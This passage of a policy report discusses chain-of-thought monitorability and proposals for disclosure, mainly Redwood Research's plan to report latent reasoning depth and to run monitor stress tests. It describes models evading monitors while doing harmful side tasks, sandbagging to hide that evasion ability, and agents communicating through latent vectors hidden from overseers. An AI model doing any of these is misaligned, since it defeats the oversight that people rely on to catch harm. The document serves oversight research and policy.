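Outsiders know about Astra's decline in monitorability because OpenAI published it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had asked for this kind of publication in January in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The forum shares Korbak and colleagues' view that chain-of-thought monitoring is valuable but fragile. Its first recommended norm is that developers create standard evaluations of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is. It wants developers to run these on their own models and put the results in model cards.

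*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the chain-of-thought text is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought adds to that detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. The paper also recommends giving third parties access to chains of thought. Lack of access limited the evaluation of Astra by Apollo Research, an outside testing organization. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare how often Astra mentioned being tested with figures for the older GPT-5.5.

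Companies publish model cards when they release a model, after they have already invested in its architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, proposes earlier reporting. It covers every general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. Redwood asks companies to do three things for these models.

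The first request is for companies to report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, using opaque serial depth as the basic measure. An outside party would verify the figures without seeing the architecture, if necessary through staff interviews and a channel for whistleblowers. Redwood suggests expressing each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. Pachocki's "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is close to this form, and would satisfy much of the request if the comparison were with a model that others can inspect. Companies should also disclose whether their agents exchange latent vectors. Depth can miss this, because two agents that share their internal memories may communicate a great deal while adding little to the longest chain of computation.

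Redwood offers another measure that is directly relevant to the dispute about Astra. A company would track how much each new method improves a model's score without written reasoning, and how much it improves the overall score. If past models gained about one point without written reasoning for every two points overall, and a looped model gains three for every two, the method is moving reasoning out of the text faster than ordinary progress does. A change in the training data made at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the loops, so a company should apply the measure to one change at a time where it can.

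The second request is for evidence about monitorability at least every six months or so, with outside experts who see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. These would include stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without being caught. The tests start with a simple instruction, move on to carefully optimized prompts, and end with training the model to evade. Training is included because a model that can sandbag might otherwise conceal how well it can evade monitoring. OpenAI's adversarial results for Astra come from instructions, so they correspond to the easier levels, and a model trained to evade would probably do better.

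The third is a published policy specifying which architectures the company considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that one of them is harmless, and how it will trade performance against oversight. In its system card, OpenAI commits not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not specify the limit. Under Redwood's proposal, outsiders could argue about the limit before a model reached it.

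The proposal's requests cover hidden reasoning and communication, but not forecasts. A company that deployed a latent planner with a decoder could meet every request without telling overseers how often the decoder omits a side effect. The company would also need to report that rate, measured on plans that the agent's own search had selected.
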